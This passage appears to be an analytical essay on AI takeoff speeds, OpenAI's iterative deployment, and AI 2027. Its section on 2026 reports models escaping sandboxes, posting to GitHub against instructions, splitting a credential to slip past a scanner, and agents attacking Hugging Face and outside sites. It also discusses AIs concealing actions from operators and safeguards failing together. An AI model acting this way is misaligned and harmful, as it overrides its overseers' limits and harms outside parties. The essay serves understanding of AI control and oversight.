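Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, argued from economics. *AI Go Foom* (Hanson, 2008) summarises Yudkowsky's case for runaway self-improvement and then answers it. Hanson mainly doubted the speed. In a later post he estimated that for an AI to go from unimportant to conquering the world in about a week, its capability would have to double some sixty times, or once every three hours. Yudkowsky thought sixty doublings was too many. He expected the AI to take some years to reach a critical point, and then to need a hundredfold to a millionfold improvement, at most about twenty doublings, before it could build advanced nanotechnology.

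Hanson also distrusted mathematical models of feedback loops, because a model that includes only two factors that speed each other up can easily produce infinite growth. Real economies have dozens of such factors, but diminishing returns also hold them back, and total growth is usually exponential, with rare jumps to a faster rate.

His case against a single winner rested on developers sharing improvements. New technologies tend to start out in many incompatible styles and then settle on a standard, which lets everyone who adopts it use everyone else's improvements. A lone project has to out-invent all of them together. If it sells its discoveries, rivals can build on them, and if it hides them, it gives up revenue that would pay for more research.

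Yudkowsky answered that AIs can't easily trade knowledge, because two systems that each learn what an apple is will store the idea in different forms. Hanson replied that this was true of academic prototypes, whose makers want to publish papers, but that commercial developers try much harder to make their systems compatible.

Language models support part of what Hanson and Yudkowsky each argued. Hanson said that an AI would have to inherit large chunks of what humans already know, and training on human text does that. But he also called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right architecture, which is close to how companies build these models. Yudkowsky was right that nobody can move a skill directly from one model to another. Improvements still spread, because researchers publish methods and change jobs, and developers can train one model on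 another's output.

Hanson uses "lumpiness" to describe whether progress comes in a few large chunks or many small ones. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he pointed out that citations to academic papers aren't lumpy in any field, and that most innovation consists of many small advances with an occasional bigger one. He also put human-level AI at least a century away and saw no sign that the AI boom then under way differed from earlier ones. As of December 2026, that forecast looks very bad. He could still be right that progress comes in small steps, but they have come much faster than he expected.

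Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, took the idea of distributed improvement further in a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*. He described a future of "comprehensive AI services", in which many AI systems each perform a bounded task, and one of the services is developing new ones. AI research is itself a collection of tasks, such as preparing data, designing networks and testing results. As software takes over more of them, AI technology improves faster and faster without any single system having to rewrite itself. Anyone who later built a superintelligent agent would release it into a world that already had services of similar ability.

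Drexler described continuous progress, but he accepted that automating research could make it extremely fast. The weak point in his picture is the division into bounded tasks. Customers often want one system that can handle a whole project, and developers found that a single model trained on broad data outperforms most specialised ones. His point that improvement can happen in the development process still holds. A company that uses its current model to help build the next one has a feedback loop, even if neither model edits itself.

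### Christiano's argument

Paul Christiano made the best-known case for continuous progress in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later argued over at length. It dispenses with most of Hanson's claims about how minds work and rests on what people have an incentive to build:

1. Many people and companies want AI that can do valuable work, and they compete to build it.
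2. A worse version of a powerful AI is easier to build than the powerful AI itself.
3. The worse version would have almost as large an effect on the world, so somebody builds it as soon as they can.
4. The same is true of a version slightly worse than that one, and so on down.

*Conclusion:* when somebody finally builds an extremely powerful AI, it is a small improvement on systems that people already use.

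Christiano argued that if a project can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, somebody could have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that would merely transform it. That earlier project would have made "absurd profits" in the meantime. A single project could leap ahead only if every investor had missed that opportunity.

Christiano applied the same reasoning to AI that improves AI. An AI that is mediocre at this work will come before one that is great at it. If AI systems contribute 1 percent as much to AI research as humans do, and their contribution doubles every year, it reaches 32 percent of the human contribution after five years and 128 percent after seven. Total research effort grows by 14 percent in the fifth year, 24 percent in the sixth and 39 percent in the seventh. AI overtakes humans in a rapidly changing world, but without a jump,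 because its contribution is still doubling once a year when this happens. Feedback would shorten the later doublings. He suggested that if AI made the whole field twice as fast, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three.

Christiano doesn't expect a calm transition. He wrote that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner, because weaker systems will already have transformed the world by the time the strongest ones arrive. Yudkowsky objected that "sooner" here means sooner relative to superintelligence, and that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence itself to arrive later. The objection is fair, because Christiano's claim gives the order of events but no dates.

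### What counts as slow

To make the disagreement testable, Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. "Complete" means that the four years must end before the one year begins. Otherwise every takeoff would count as slow, because output also doubles over any four years that include a one-year doubling.

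| Time for output to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 23 years (roughly the present rate) | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Christiano's "slow" takeoff would have world output grow by 19 percent a year for four years, a rate it has never reached in even one year. China's economy grew by about 10 percent a year, just over half that rate, during its three fastest decades, and people regard that as one of the most dramatic transformations in history. According to Astral Codex Ten, Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

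Christiano's test measures economic output because people care about it and governments already count it, but output is a poor guide to whether AI is improving smoothly. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that AI could accelerate gradually and still have little effect on the economy until just before it dominates. Suppose the AI part of the economy is tiny and quadruples every year, while everything else grows by 3 percent. The first one-year doubling of total output starts when the AI part is about half the size of the rest. Total output has grown by only 67 percent over the previous four years, short of the doubling needed for a slow takeoff, so the test classes this takeoff as fast even though the AI part grew at a steady rate. If the AI part had tripled each year instead, the takeoff would have counted as slow.

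Yudkowsky expects the test to fail for a different reason. He thinks laws and institutions will keep AI from raising output much, however capable it becomes. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day hardly speeds up vaccination, because most of the time goes to other steps, and AIs that could build houses would face the same planning rules that stop people from building them. He expects growth to stay near its usual rate until an AI powerful enough to ignore the rules ends the world.

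Anyone who expects superintelligence to transform the economy before 2030 should expect a fast takeoff by this definition, even if every model is only slightly better than the last. Growth in 2025 and 2026 has been around 3 percent. If output doubled in 2029, a slow takeoff would require it to have also doubled over the previous four years, which would take growth of about 37 percent in both 2027 and 2028. Christiano made a similar concession in his exchange with Yudkowsky, saying that if AI remade the physical world as early as 2025, his prediction would be wrong because important assumptions behind it would have failed.

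### Competition

The argument for continuous progress assumes that many well-funded groups are already working hard on AI. Go is a counterexample, because programs improved slowly for years while only small teams worked on them. DeepMind then entered the field with far more money and researchers, and its program quickly passed the best humans. A company with a comparable lead in general AI might do the same.

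Christiano agreed that neglected technologies can improve abruptly when somebody invests in them, but he expected AI to be attracting heavy investment by the time it mattered. In 2021 he guessed that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research, and that this would rise to something like trillions. A newcomer would then be competing with an industry that had already tried most of the ideas that were cheap to test. Spending has since risen, as he predicted, and no company today could surprise the others just by taking AI seriously.

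But competition to build AI doesn't guarantee that people use each version as it comes. Yudkowsky pointed out that Christiano assumes developers can control their strongest systems. A careful company that can't control its model may hold it back, and then nobody has time to use the intermediate version and adapt to it. Christiano accepted a related exception, saying that a hard takeoff is very likely if, for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities, people won't or can't use it to speed up AI research and then one day become willing. A long ban that ended suddenly could have this effect if AI kept improving in other ways during the ban.

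### Useful worse versions

Yudkowsky's main complaint was that a near miss often has almost no value. An AI with 19 of the 20 necessary insights doesn't have 95 percent of the ability, and 95 percent of the ability doesn't produce 95 percent of the effect. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first powered aeroplane, but the prototypes were not just slower versions of it.

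Examples like these depend on how narrowly one defines the product. Before Bitcoin, people sent money through banks, and before Amazon, they ordered books by post. AI Impacts argues that a new invention may start at a high level on a measure specific to it, but if that measure matters, older methods have usually already made progress on a broader one. For AI, the broader measure is something like the ability to get intellectual work done. An AI that suddenly did much better on it would compete with people already using the previous generation of software.

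The two men disagreed about Codex, an AI that writes code, which OpenAI had just released. Yudkowsky said it had "suddenly popped into existence" at a high level. Christiano thought it was an impressive demonstration but not useful. He predicted that coding assistants would be poor at first, then slightly less poor, and would eventually speed up programming a great deal, all well before anything drastic happened. Coding assistants did go through those stages, publicly over several years. This is good evidence that weak versions of AI can pay for themselves, at least where the customer can check the result and throw away the failures.

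Christiano's economic argument doesn't cover abilities whose weak versions have no market. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that wants to act against its operators. If it can hide only 95 percent of what it does, it has every reason to behave, because they would catch it. If it can hide everything, it has reason to act. Its behaviour changes suddenly even if its ability to hide grew smoothly. No investor pays for the intermediate stages of that ability, and nobody outside the system sees them.

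### Hidden thresholds

Sudden-break theorists point to the gap between chimpanzees and humans as evidence of a threshold. Christiano replied that natural selection never favoured chimpanzees for being economically useful, whereas AI developers select for usefulness at every step. If generality helps, developers will accept a slow or expensive system to get it early. The first general AIs should therefore be weak, and people will have them long before general AI can transform the world.

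Yudkowsky found this plausible as a claim about technology, but said the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Christiano's argument requires an AI that is general enough to double the world economy in four years but can't design its own successor, and this AI must arrive at least four years before one that can. Showing that the first general systems are weak doesn't show how long they will stay weak. Somebody might give the same design a hundred times more computing power the following year. Yudkowsky added that, with a feedback loop, an AI that is mediocre at improving itself might precede one that is great at it by a month or an hour.

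The argument from incentives gives the order of events, but not how long each stage lasts. Christiano estimates that from the present rate of progress. If AI now needs about a year to become twice as useful, it should need about that long when it draws level with human researchers, unless spending rises very quickly. This extrapolation is reasonable, but it would fail if there were a threshold at which progress suddenly sped up.

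*What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* estimates the time from AI that could readily do 20 percent of the world's cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. It gives about a 10 percent chance that this takes less than three months, 25 percent less than a year, 50 percent less than three years and 80 percent less than ten years. The transition could be short partly because AI research is likely to be automated before most other work.

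### Eleven reasons to expect a jump

AI Impacts published its review of the question in February 2018, within a day of Christiano's essay. It first noted that large jumps are rare in technology generally, then considered whether anything about AGI makes one more likely. The table lists the review's eleven arguments, with the two about human evolution in one row.

| Reason to expect a jump | AI Impacts' reply |
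|---|---|
| Humans far outdid other apes after a small change, perhaps only in brain size | Evolution didn't select for what humans excel at, and sharing ideas may explain much of the success |
| AI that improves AI creates a feedback loop | Such loops are common and rarely grow fast enough to dominate |
| Intelligence may be one simple algorithm | People have invented many simple things, and jumps are still rare |
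| After the first AGI, copies are cheap | The copies replace equally cheap copies of slightly worse software |
| Finding a design takes more computing power than running it, so there will be plenty left to run AGIs | The same reply applies |
| The first example of a new technology may start at a high level | Broader measures would show earlier progress |
| The game-playing program AlphaZero may have been a jump | One jump among many areas of AI says little about the others |
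| An AI that matches humans at their best skills will exceed them at the rest | People can use partial tools long before then |
| Value can jump at a threshold even if the technology doesn't | Developers spend more to reach a valuable threshold, which offsets the gain |
| Overtaking humans is itself a threshold | Human skill varies widely, and machines overtake people at different tasks at different times |

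The most interesting reply concerns valuable thresholds. AI Impacts imagines that a gun becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets travel slightly faster than 500 metres a second. Manufacturers who can only reach 100 metres a second would then be willing to pay nearly a hundred times as much to make a gun that exceeds the threshold. When they succeed, bullet speed jumps, but value for money doesn't, because the new gun costs so much more. Nuclear weapons may be a real example, since they brought a huge jump in explosive power per kilogram, though not obviously in destruction per dollar.

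This works only if the manufacturers know where the threshold is. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody knows where the thresholds in AI are, and people won't spend heavily to reach a threshold they don't know about. A company that crossed one by accident would get the whole gain without spending more than usual.

Eleven weak arguments might also add up to a strong one. If each had an independent 5 percent chance of being right, the chance that at least one was right would be 43 percent. But they are not independent. Easy copying, for instance, can enlarge a jump caused by something else, but can't start one. With six independent arguments, the chance falls to 26 percent, which is still too high to ignore.

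Yudkowsky complained that essays arguing for continuous progress treat it as the default and then show that each argument against it might fail. Someone could instead treat a fast takeoff as the default and rebut the arguments for a slow one. The rarity of past jumps is a reason to treat smooth progress as the default, but its strength depends on whether AI belongs with other technologies, which the two sides dispute.

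### Whether growth would keep accelerating

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad questions an assumption that both sides tend to share, that AI growth will keep accelerating until AI is far beyond humans. He argues that an intelligence explosion requires this sustained acceleration as well as a fast start, and that its defenders have given too little reason to expect it. Chalmers, for example, assumed that a more intelligent system is proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. If the gains instead shrink with each generation, intelligence can level off, which Good's argument does not rule out.

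Thorstad gives several reasons to expect shrinking gains. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up the doubling of transistors on a chip took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Physical limits and shortages of energy or materials eventually stop any exponential trend. Adding computing power also brings diminishing returns. In chess, each doubling of computing power adds only roughly the same number of rating points.

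Bottlenecks are another reason to expect continuous progress. If AI makes nine tenths of a research process instantaneous and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process is only ten times faster. In Luuk's simulations of a purely digital task, a highly intelligent agent finished 8.6 times faster than an ordinary one. When 10 of the 100 possible discoveries needed slow outside approval, its advantage fell to 2.8 times.

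These are good reasons to expect resistance, but the chip figures also show how weak it can be. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, so an 18-fold increase in researchers over that period means that each doubling needed only about 15 percent more researchers than the one before. People designed those chips, but if the chips had designed themselves, and each doubling had made them more than 15 percent better at the work, the doublings would have come faster and faster.

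Whether progress in chess looks steady or exponential depends on the scale. Under the Elo rating system, a player who starts level with an opponent and gains 400 points can expect to score ten points for every one the opponent scores, and after another 400, a hundred. Steady gains in rating are therefore exponential gains in this ratio, and nobody knows which is the better model for intelligence. Yudkowsky answered the worry about shrinking gains by pointing to evolution. Natural selection applied roughly constant pressure to the human lineage, and he saw no sign that each further improvement in the brain had taken exponentially longer. This is some evidence about progress up to human-level intelligence, but very little about progress beyond it.

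Thorstad's critique also counts against Christiano, who expects economic growth to keep accelerating until world output doubles in four years, and then in one. If ideas get harder to find faster than AI can supply researchers, neither doubling happens.

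## The case for releasing AI in steps

Christiano forecasts what people will build. OpenAI based a policy on a similar forecast. The policy, called iterative deployment, means releasing a series of increasingly capable systems to learn from each one. If progress is continuous, today's AI is a preview of tomorrow's, and letting people use it can show what will go wrong.

### From GPT-2 to a policy

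OpenAI didn't start out with this policy. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but held back the full version because it feared malicious use. It published a much smaller version first, then larger ones, and released the full model in November. No wave of misuse followed, and many people came to see the caution as silly.

In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued that a gradual transition to AGI is better than a sudden one. Releasing systems in steps would give people and governments time to see what AI does, adapt the economy and pass laws while the stakes were still fairly low. OpenAI also doubted plans made in the abstract, because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. It wanted to avoid situations with only "one shot to get it right".

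This is an argument about what is desirable, and it doesn't depend on AI improving gradually. OpenAI wrote that an AGI able to speed up its own development could cause major changes surprisingly quickly, and it expected the end of the transition to be fast even if the start was slow. It also said it would significantly change its plans if the harms of release, such as helping malicious users or accelerating an unsafe race, came to outweigh the benefits.

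OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in 2025, bases the policy on a claim about the technology instead. The company wrote that it used to see AGI as a discontinuous moment, when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. (It had said nearly the same in 2023, so the change of mind was older than the statement.) The reasoning goes roughly like this:

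1. If AGI arrives in a jump, the systems before it are too different to teach anyone much about it. Developers can only rehearse for the moment, by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous.
2. If AGI is one step in a series, each system resembles the next, so the failures of one are a guide to the failures of its successor.
3. Real use exposes failures that laboratory tests miss.
4. AI has so far grown more useful steadily.

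*Conclusion:* releasing each system helps to make the next one safe.

OpenAI gave GPT-2 as its example of the rehearsal in step 1. That seems a strange classification, because OpenAI released the model in stages and could have stopped at any of them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, made this point in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. GPT-2 could do things no earlier model could, nobody knew what the effects would be, and critics wanted OpenAI to publish the whole model at once. It turned out to have no effects, but he thinks iterative deployment is meant to test guesses about a model's effects while the model can still be turned off.

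### How quickly the lessons have to arrive

The four steps do not account for the time a company needs to notice a problem in a released system, understand it and build the solution into the next one. Even continuous progress can be too fast to allow this.

In the imaginary field described earlier, each year's worth of progress takes 20 percent less time than the last. Suppose a developer there releases a new system after each step and needs three months to learn from it. The first seven steps are long enough for this. The eighth takes only two and a half months, so from then on each system arrives before the developer has finished learning from the last. By the twentieth step, the lessons are many systems out of date. Releasing in steps therefore stops working after about four years, even though progress never jumps.

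So iterative deployment needs progress to be continuous and slow, or at least slower than the work of fixing problems. OpenAI came close to admitting this in its 2023 statement, which said that a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe and that AGI projects would probably have to coordinate to slow down at critical moments. The 2025 argument mostly leaves this out.

The benefit to society is limited in a similar way, because release lets people adapt only to the AI they use. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI observed that most of the world still thought of AI as chatbots and better search, and called the gap between how most people used AI and what it could do "immense". People who use a powerful system only to rewrite emails get little practice with the rest of what it can do.

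### The straight shot

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, chose the opposite of releasing AI in steps. In June 2024, he announced a new company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, as Hetzner (2024) reported in *Fortune*. SSI describes itself as the world's first "straight-shot" lab, with a safe superintelligence as its only goal and product. Sutskever told Bloomberg that the company "will not do anything else" until it reaches that goal, according to the news site OODA Loop.

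This plan appeals because it frees SSI from customers, launch dates and quarterly revenue. SSI wrote that it would advance AI's abilities as fast as possible while making sure safety always stayed ahead, and that this would let it "scale in peace". But without users, SSI has to rely on its own tests to judge whether safety is ahead. If step 3 of OpenAI's argument is right, those tests will miss problems that SSI would discover only after releasing a superintelligence.

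A straight shot is possible even if the technology improves gradually. SSI could build fifty models, each slightly better than the one before, and release only the last. The public would then see almost exactly the sudden break that the familiar Singularity story describes, despite years of steady improvement inside the company.

Sutskever has since moved some way towards OpenAI's position. The Marketing AI Institute quotes him as saying that "even in the straight shot scenario" there would still be a gradual release. He was speaking to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in an interview that *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) dates to November 25. He was also considering releasing a product earlier, partly because superintelligence might take a long time.

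He also gave a technical reason. He pictured a superintelligence more as something that keeps learning on the job than as a finished mind. If so, no laboratory could fully test it in advance, because some of its abilities wouldn't exist yet. The two plans still differ mainly on when people should start using the systems. OpenAI wants people to use the weak ones, while SSI could still wait until it has a very strong one.

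### When old lessons stop working

Mowshowitz accepts iterative deployment for now, with suitable precautions, but he disputes step 2. He expects "phase changes", points at which the precautions that worked for one model either stop working for the next or no longer match the threat. A phase change doesn't require a jump in ability. A model might become slightly better at recognising tests, for example, and begin to pass all of them for the wrong reason. He also thinks safety methods are likely to fail at about the time when failure becomes dangerous, because greater ability causes both.

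OpenAI uses several safeguards because any one might fail, so that serious harm would occur only if all of them failed. How much this helps depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose a model has a one in ten chance of getting past each of five safeguards. If the chances are independent, it gets past all five one time in 100,000. Mowshowitz thinks that the skills that defeat one safeguard mostly defeat the others, and that in a crisis four extra safeguards might add at most as much protection as one independent safeguard. The model would then get past all five at least one time in a hundred.

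OpenAI partly concedes this, writing in 2025 that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also said that if a model became too risky for general release, it might test the model in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release tools the AI had developed instead of the AI itself. These measures preserve a series of steps, but each step exposes fewer people to the AI. A few hundred trusted users won't discover everything that millions would, though the company can more easily undo the damage if they discover something bad.

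The concession doesn't extend to superintelligence. In *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI wrote that obviously nobody should deploy superintelligence without being able to "robustly align and control" it, so developers must know how to do this before release. Iterative deployment of earlier systems can help them prepare, but at some point they must rely on another kind of evidence, and OpenAI hasn't said how anyone would recognise that point.

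Mowshowitz argues that iterative deployment is good if and only if developers use it partly to work out when to stop. He adds that AI improves exponentially, so a company that waits until the harm is obvious will respond too late. He would also allow bolder steps when a company runs the model on its own computers and can withdraw it than when anyone can download and keep the weights (the numbers that make up the model). By that standard, OpenAI needed to be more careful with GPT-2, whose weights it eventually released, than with ChatGPT.

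### What a release does to the race, and to the evidence

OpenAI called its release of ChatGPT a Rorschach test. People who expected continuous progress saw a chance to learn, and people who expected a jump saw a setback for safety. Mowshowitz thinks this misses the main effects. ChatGPT was a "starting gun" that brought enormous interest and spending into AI. It also gave OpenAI far more capital and helped make it a product company. Those effects could be good or bad, but they don't depend on whether progress is smooth. Release also lets rivals copy a model's abilities, and it gets everyone into the habit of releasing models as soon as they are ready.

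The race between developers leaves less time for iterative deployment. Developers learn from each release, but it also gives their competitors a reason to hurry. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. Defenders of release can fairly reply that withholding products doesn't end a race, since SSI had no product and still promised to go as fast as possible. In its 2023 statement, OpenAI also argued that wide access spreads power and brings in more people with new ideas.

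Mowshowitz suspects that OpenAI's policy is primarily a business decision, and that its agreement with the safety argument is "essentially a coincidence". If he is right, OpenAI will keep the policy only as long as it is profitable. By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had already narrowed the policy. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that both were releasing models to selected partners first and slowing some releases, though neither was stopping.

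A gradual public record is therefore weaker evidence that the technology itself improved gradually. OpenAI had already trained the full GPT-2 model in February 2019, for example, but released it in progressively larger versions over nine months. A plot of those versions would have shown steady progress, but it would have reflected OpenAI's release schedule, not how AI improves. A company could also make a real jump look gradual by selling weakened versions of one new system first. Or it could create the appearance of a jump by holding back several good models and then releasing the best.

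The public record is still evidence about incentives. Companies have found that they can make money from each intermediate version, as Christiano predicted, and a firm that smoothed over a large jump by holding it back would lose revenue while its rivals caught up. This has been true of the market so far, but any company can decide tomorrow to keep its best model for itself.

### What 2026 taught, and where

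In 2026 OpenAI's models failed in several new ways, and the company twice stopped training its strongest models. These cases are a fair test of step 3 because they show how a leading developer found its problems.

The first case, and the one OpenAI likes best, comes from *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on July 20. It describes a model that OpenAI built to work alone for very long periods and opened only to limited internal use. Earlier models gave up when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment that restricts what a model can access, but the new one often kept trying. In one test, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat system. The benchmark's rules asked participants to submit results on the public site GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a hole in the sandbox and submitted them there.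 Another time, a scanner blocked a message because it contained an access credential. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running.

OpenAI's existing tests had missed this kind of behaviour. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and built a monitor that checks whole sessions, because each action in a harmful sequence can look harmless by itself. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and missed only incidents that the company judged minor. OpenAI restored limited access and concluded that the experience supported iterative deployment.

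That is a reasonable conclusion about known failures, though replaying old situations can't reveal much about new ones. The same case also supports Mowshowitz. OpenAI had learned very little about the sandbox's security from the earlier models' good behaviour, since those models weren't persistent enough to find the hole. Withdrawing a model also doesn't undo everything it did. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other participants had already read it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by a competitor's model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

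A much worse failure was already under way. During cybersecurity evaluations in July, for which OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards, thousands of its AI agents escaped their sandbox and hundreds took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), adds that a research model OpenAI never planned to release was mainly responsible. The agents had turned an internal software service into a message board. It crashed on July 4, and staff began treating the crash as a security incident the next day. According to Kahn, OpenAI discovered the attack itself on July 20, the day it published its favourable account of the earlier case.

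That account and the attack did not directly contradict each other, because the account was about staff using a model for work and the attack came out of a test. But one part of the company hadn't applied what another had learned. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that monitoring had concentrated on internal deployment and the main training runs, and didn't cover all other runs in which models used tools.

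In that announcement, on August 18, OpenAI disclosed the first pause. It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run remained on hold. It cited the attack and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the top level on OpenAI's scale of cyber ability. It extended monitoring to all tool-using training and evaluation of models at least as capable as Sol, Astra's predecessor. If staff couldn't show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm was false, they were to pause the activity. Monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as running the monitored models.

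The first known test of the new rules came on September 20, and they only partly worked. An agent was training on a search task with a stored copy of the web in place of the live internet. It found a gap in the system that looks up internet addresses and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's incident report, which says OpenAI had assumed that the model couldn't reach the internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. Only the second assumption was right. An alarm went off within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown then failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours, five times as long as the August rule allowed.

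OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. The changes since then amount to moving its main checks from release back to training. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" abilities needed adequate safeguards before deployment, and only a "Critical" one needed them during development. In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, the company wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, then divides a model's life into three stages, with a safety review before each move to the next. 日本時事新聞 summarises them:

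| Stage | Where the model works | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Research | In isolated environments, for training and tests | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Outside isolation, in employees' daily work | Alignment, automatic filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | With the public and other organisations | Alignment, filters and investigation afterwards |

OpenAI now runs frontier training without an internet connection, and a central system can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. OpenAI said it keeps such tight control before release because research models haven't finished their safety training, researchers sometimes run far larger teams of agents than any customer does (10,000 agents on one mathematical problem), and training involves huge numbers of actions that no person reviews one by one. These reasons imply that a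 model can be at its most dangerous months before anyone outside the company has heard of it, whereas in 2019 OpenAI treated publication as the dangerous moment.

Public release revealed none of the problems behind the two pauses. They arose in evaluation and training, and the earlier sandbox failures arose in internal use. Public release could hardly have exposed them, since customers get a finished model with its safeguards on. OpenAI may well have learned other things from public release, about misuse for example, that don't lead to pauses and so don't appear in this record. But the stepwise exposure that helped most in 2026 happened out of public view, and it gives society none of the time to adapt that OpenAI promised in 2023.

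Outsiders still suffered some of the harm. Hugging Face never agreed to test an unreleased model. According to TechSpot, an OpenAI agent got around the restrictions on an Australian government site for Medicare statistics in June, and the authorities heard about it in September. Outsiders also helped detect problems. The research group Transluce reported signs that OpenAI's agents had tried to break into a cryptocurrency exchange and a US Education Department website. OpenAI had not confirmed either attempt by late September.

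In November OpenAI brought Transluce, Apollo Research, Goodfire and METR inside the company to examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring, as OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes. This lets a few outsiders see models before release. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that independent review before training might be important "at some point".

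## The case that visible progress can end in a fast acceleration

Supporters of a third position accept that AI has improved gradually and mostly in public. They expect this to continue until AI can do most AI research, and then expect a sharp acceleration, with years' worth of progress made in months. Much of that progress would happen inside AI companies, between the training of a model and its release.

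These supporters agree with Christiano about the order of events but are closer to Yudkowsky on how quickly the last ones could follow. They have to explain why progress that has been smooth for years would accelerate at that point.

### A company called OpenBrain

The best-known version of this view is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story that describes month by month how a fictional company, OpenBrain, builds superintelligence while its rivals trail three to nine months behind. The group, which included former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, drew on trends, about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

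OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. By early 2026, its model Agent-1 lets it improve its algorithms 50 percent faster than it could without AI, and it releases Agent-1 once competitors match its previous model. In January 2027, Agent-2 triples the pace. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself, partly because the model could hack into servers and install copies of itself, and partly to use it for research. By March, 200,000 copies of Agent-3 do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders running at 30 times human speed. Research is still only four times faster than it would be without AI, because coding is no longer the bottleneck. By June it is ten times faster, and the human staff wake each morning to another week's worth of progress. The public gets a smaller version, Agent-3-mini, in July. In the ending where the race continues, superintelligence arrives in December.

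In the story, ten times faster algorithmic progress makes AI as a whole improve only about five times faster, because about half of ordinary progress comes from extra computing power, which still grows at its usual rate.

The title is misleading because, although the group considered 2027 the single most likely year, its median estimates were later. Scott Alexander, a member of the group, suggested treating the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The group has since revised its dates.

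This view keeps one of the four claims in the familiar picture of the Singularity, suddenness, though on a scale of months. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, call Bostrom's takeoff of minutes, hours or days very unlikely, because training a new model alone takes about three months. They add that the latest language models are arguably already at human level by the standards of the older discussion, yet superintelligence hasn't followed.

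The view drops the claim that AI arrives as a complete system, since Agent-3 has many weaker predecessors, several of them on sale. Development is still partly secret. OpenBrain is a known company with about 3,000 employees, officials get briefings on its models, and Chinese spies steal one. But for the first half of 2027, the public can't use the AI that is doing the company's research, and few people know how good it is.

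Kokotajlo and colleagues treat unpredictability as a matter of degree. They forecast 2025 and 2026 mainly by extending trends, but said their uncertainty grew substantially after that, when AI-driven research starts to change the trends themselves. They said events in 2027 could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster than in their scenario. Vinge made the stronger claim that the old models stop working once humans no longer do the inventing.

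### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

The pace of the story comes from a separate forecast, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025). It starts from the assumption that a "superhuman coder" exists by March 2027. This is an AI that does any coding job in AI research as well as the best human, but much faster and cheaply enough to run in large numbers. For each later milestone, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long human researchers would need to reach it with no AI help and no extra computing power for training, and then how much AI would speed up the work.

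| Milestone | Speed of software research compared with humans alone | Human-only time to the next milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 times | 4 years | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 times | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 times | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 times | | April 2028 |

Humans working without AI would need a total of 118 years to close the gaps, compared with 13 months in the forecast. Each gap requires about five times as much work as the one before, but research also speeds up by a factor of five, then ten, then eight, so each gap takes only four or five months. If research sped up by a factor of three each time, each gap would take noticeably longer than the last.

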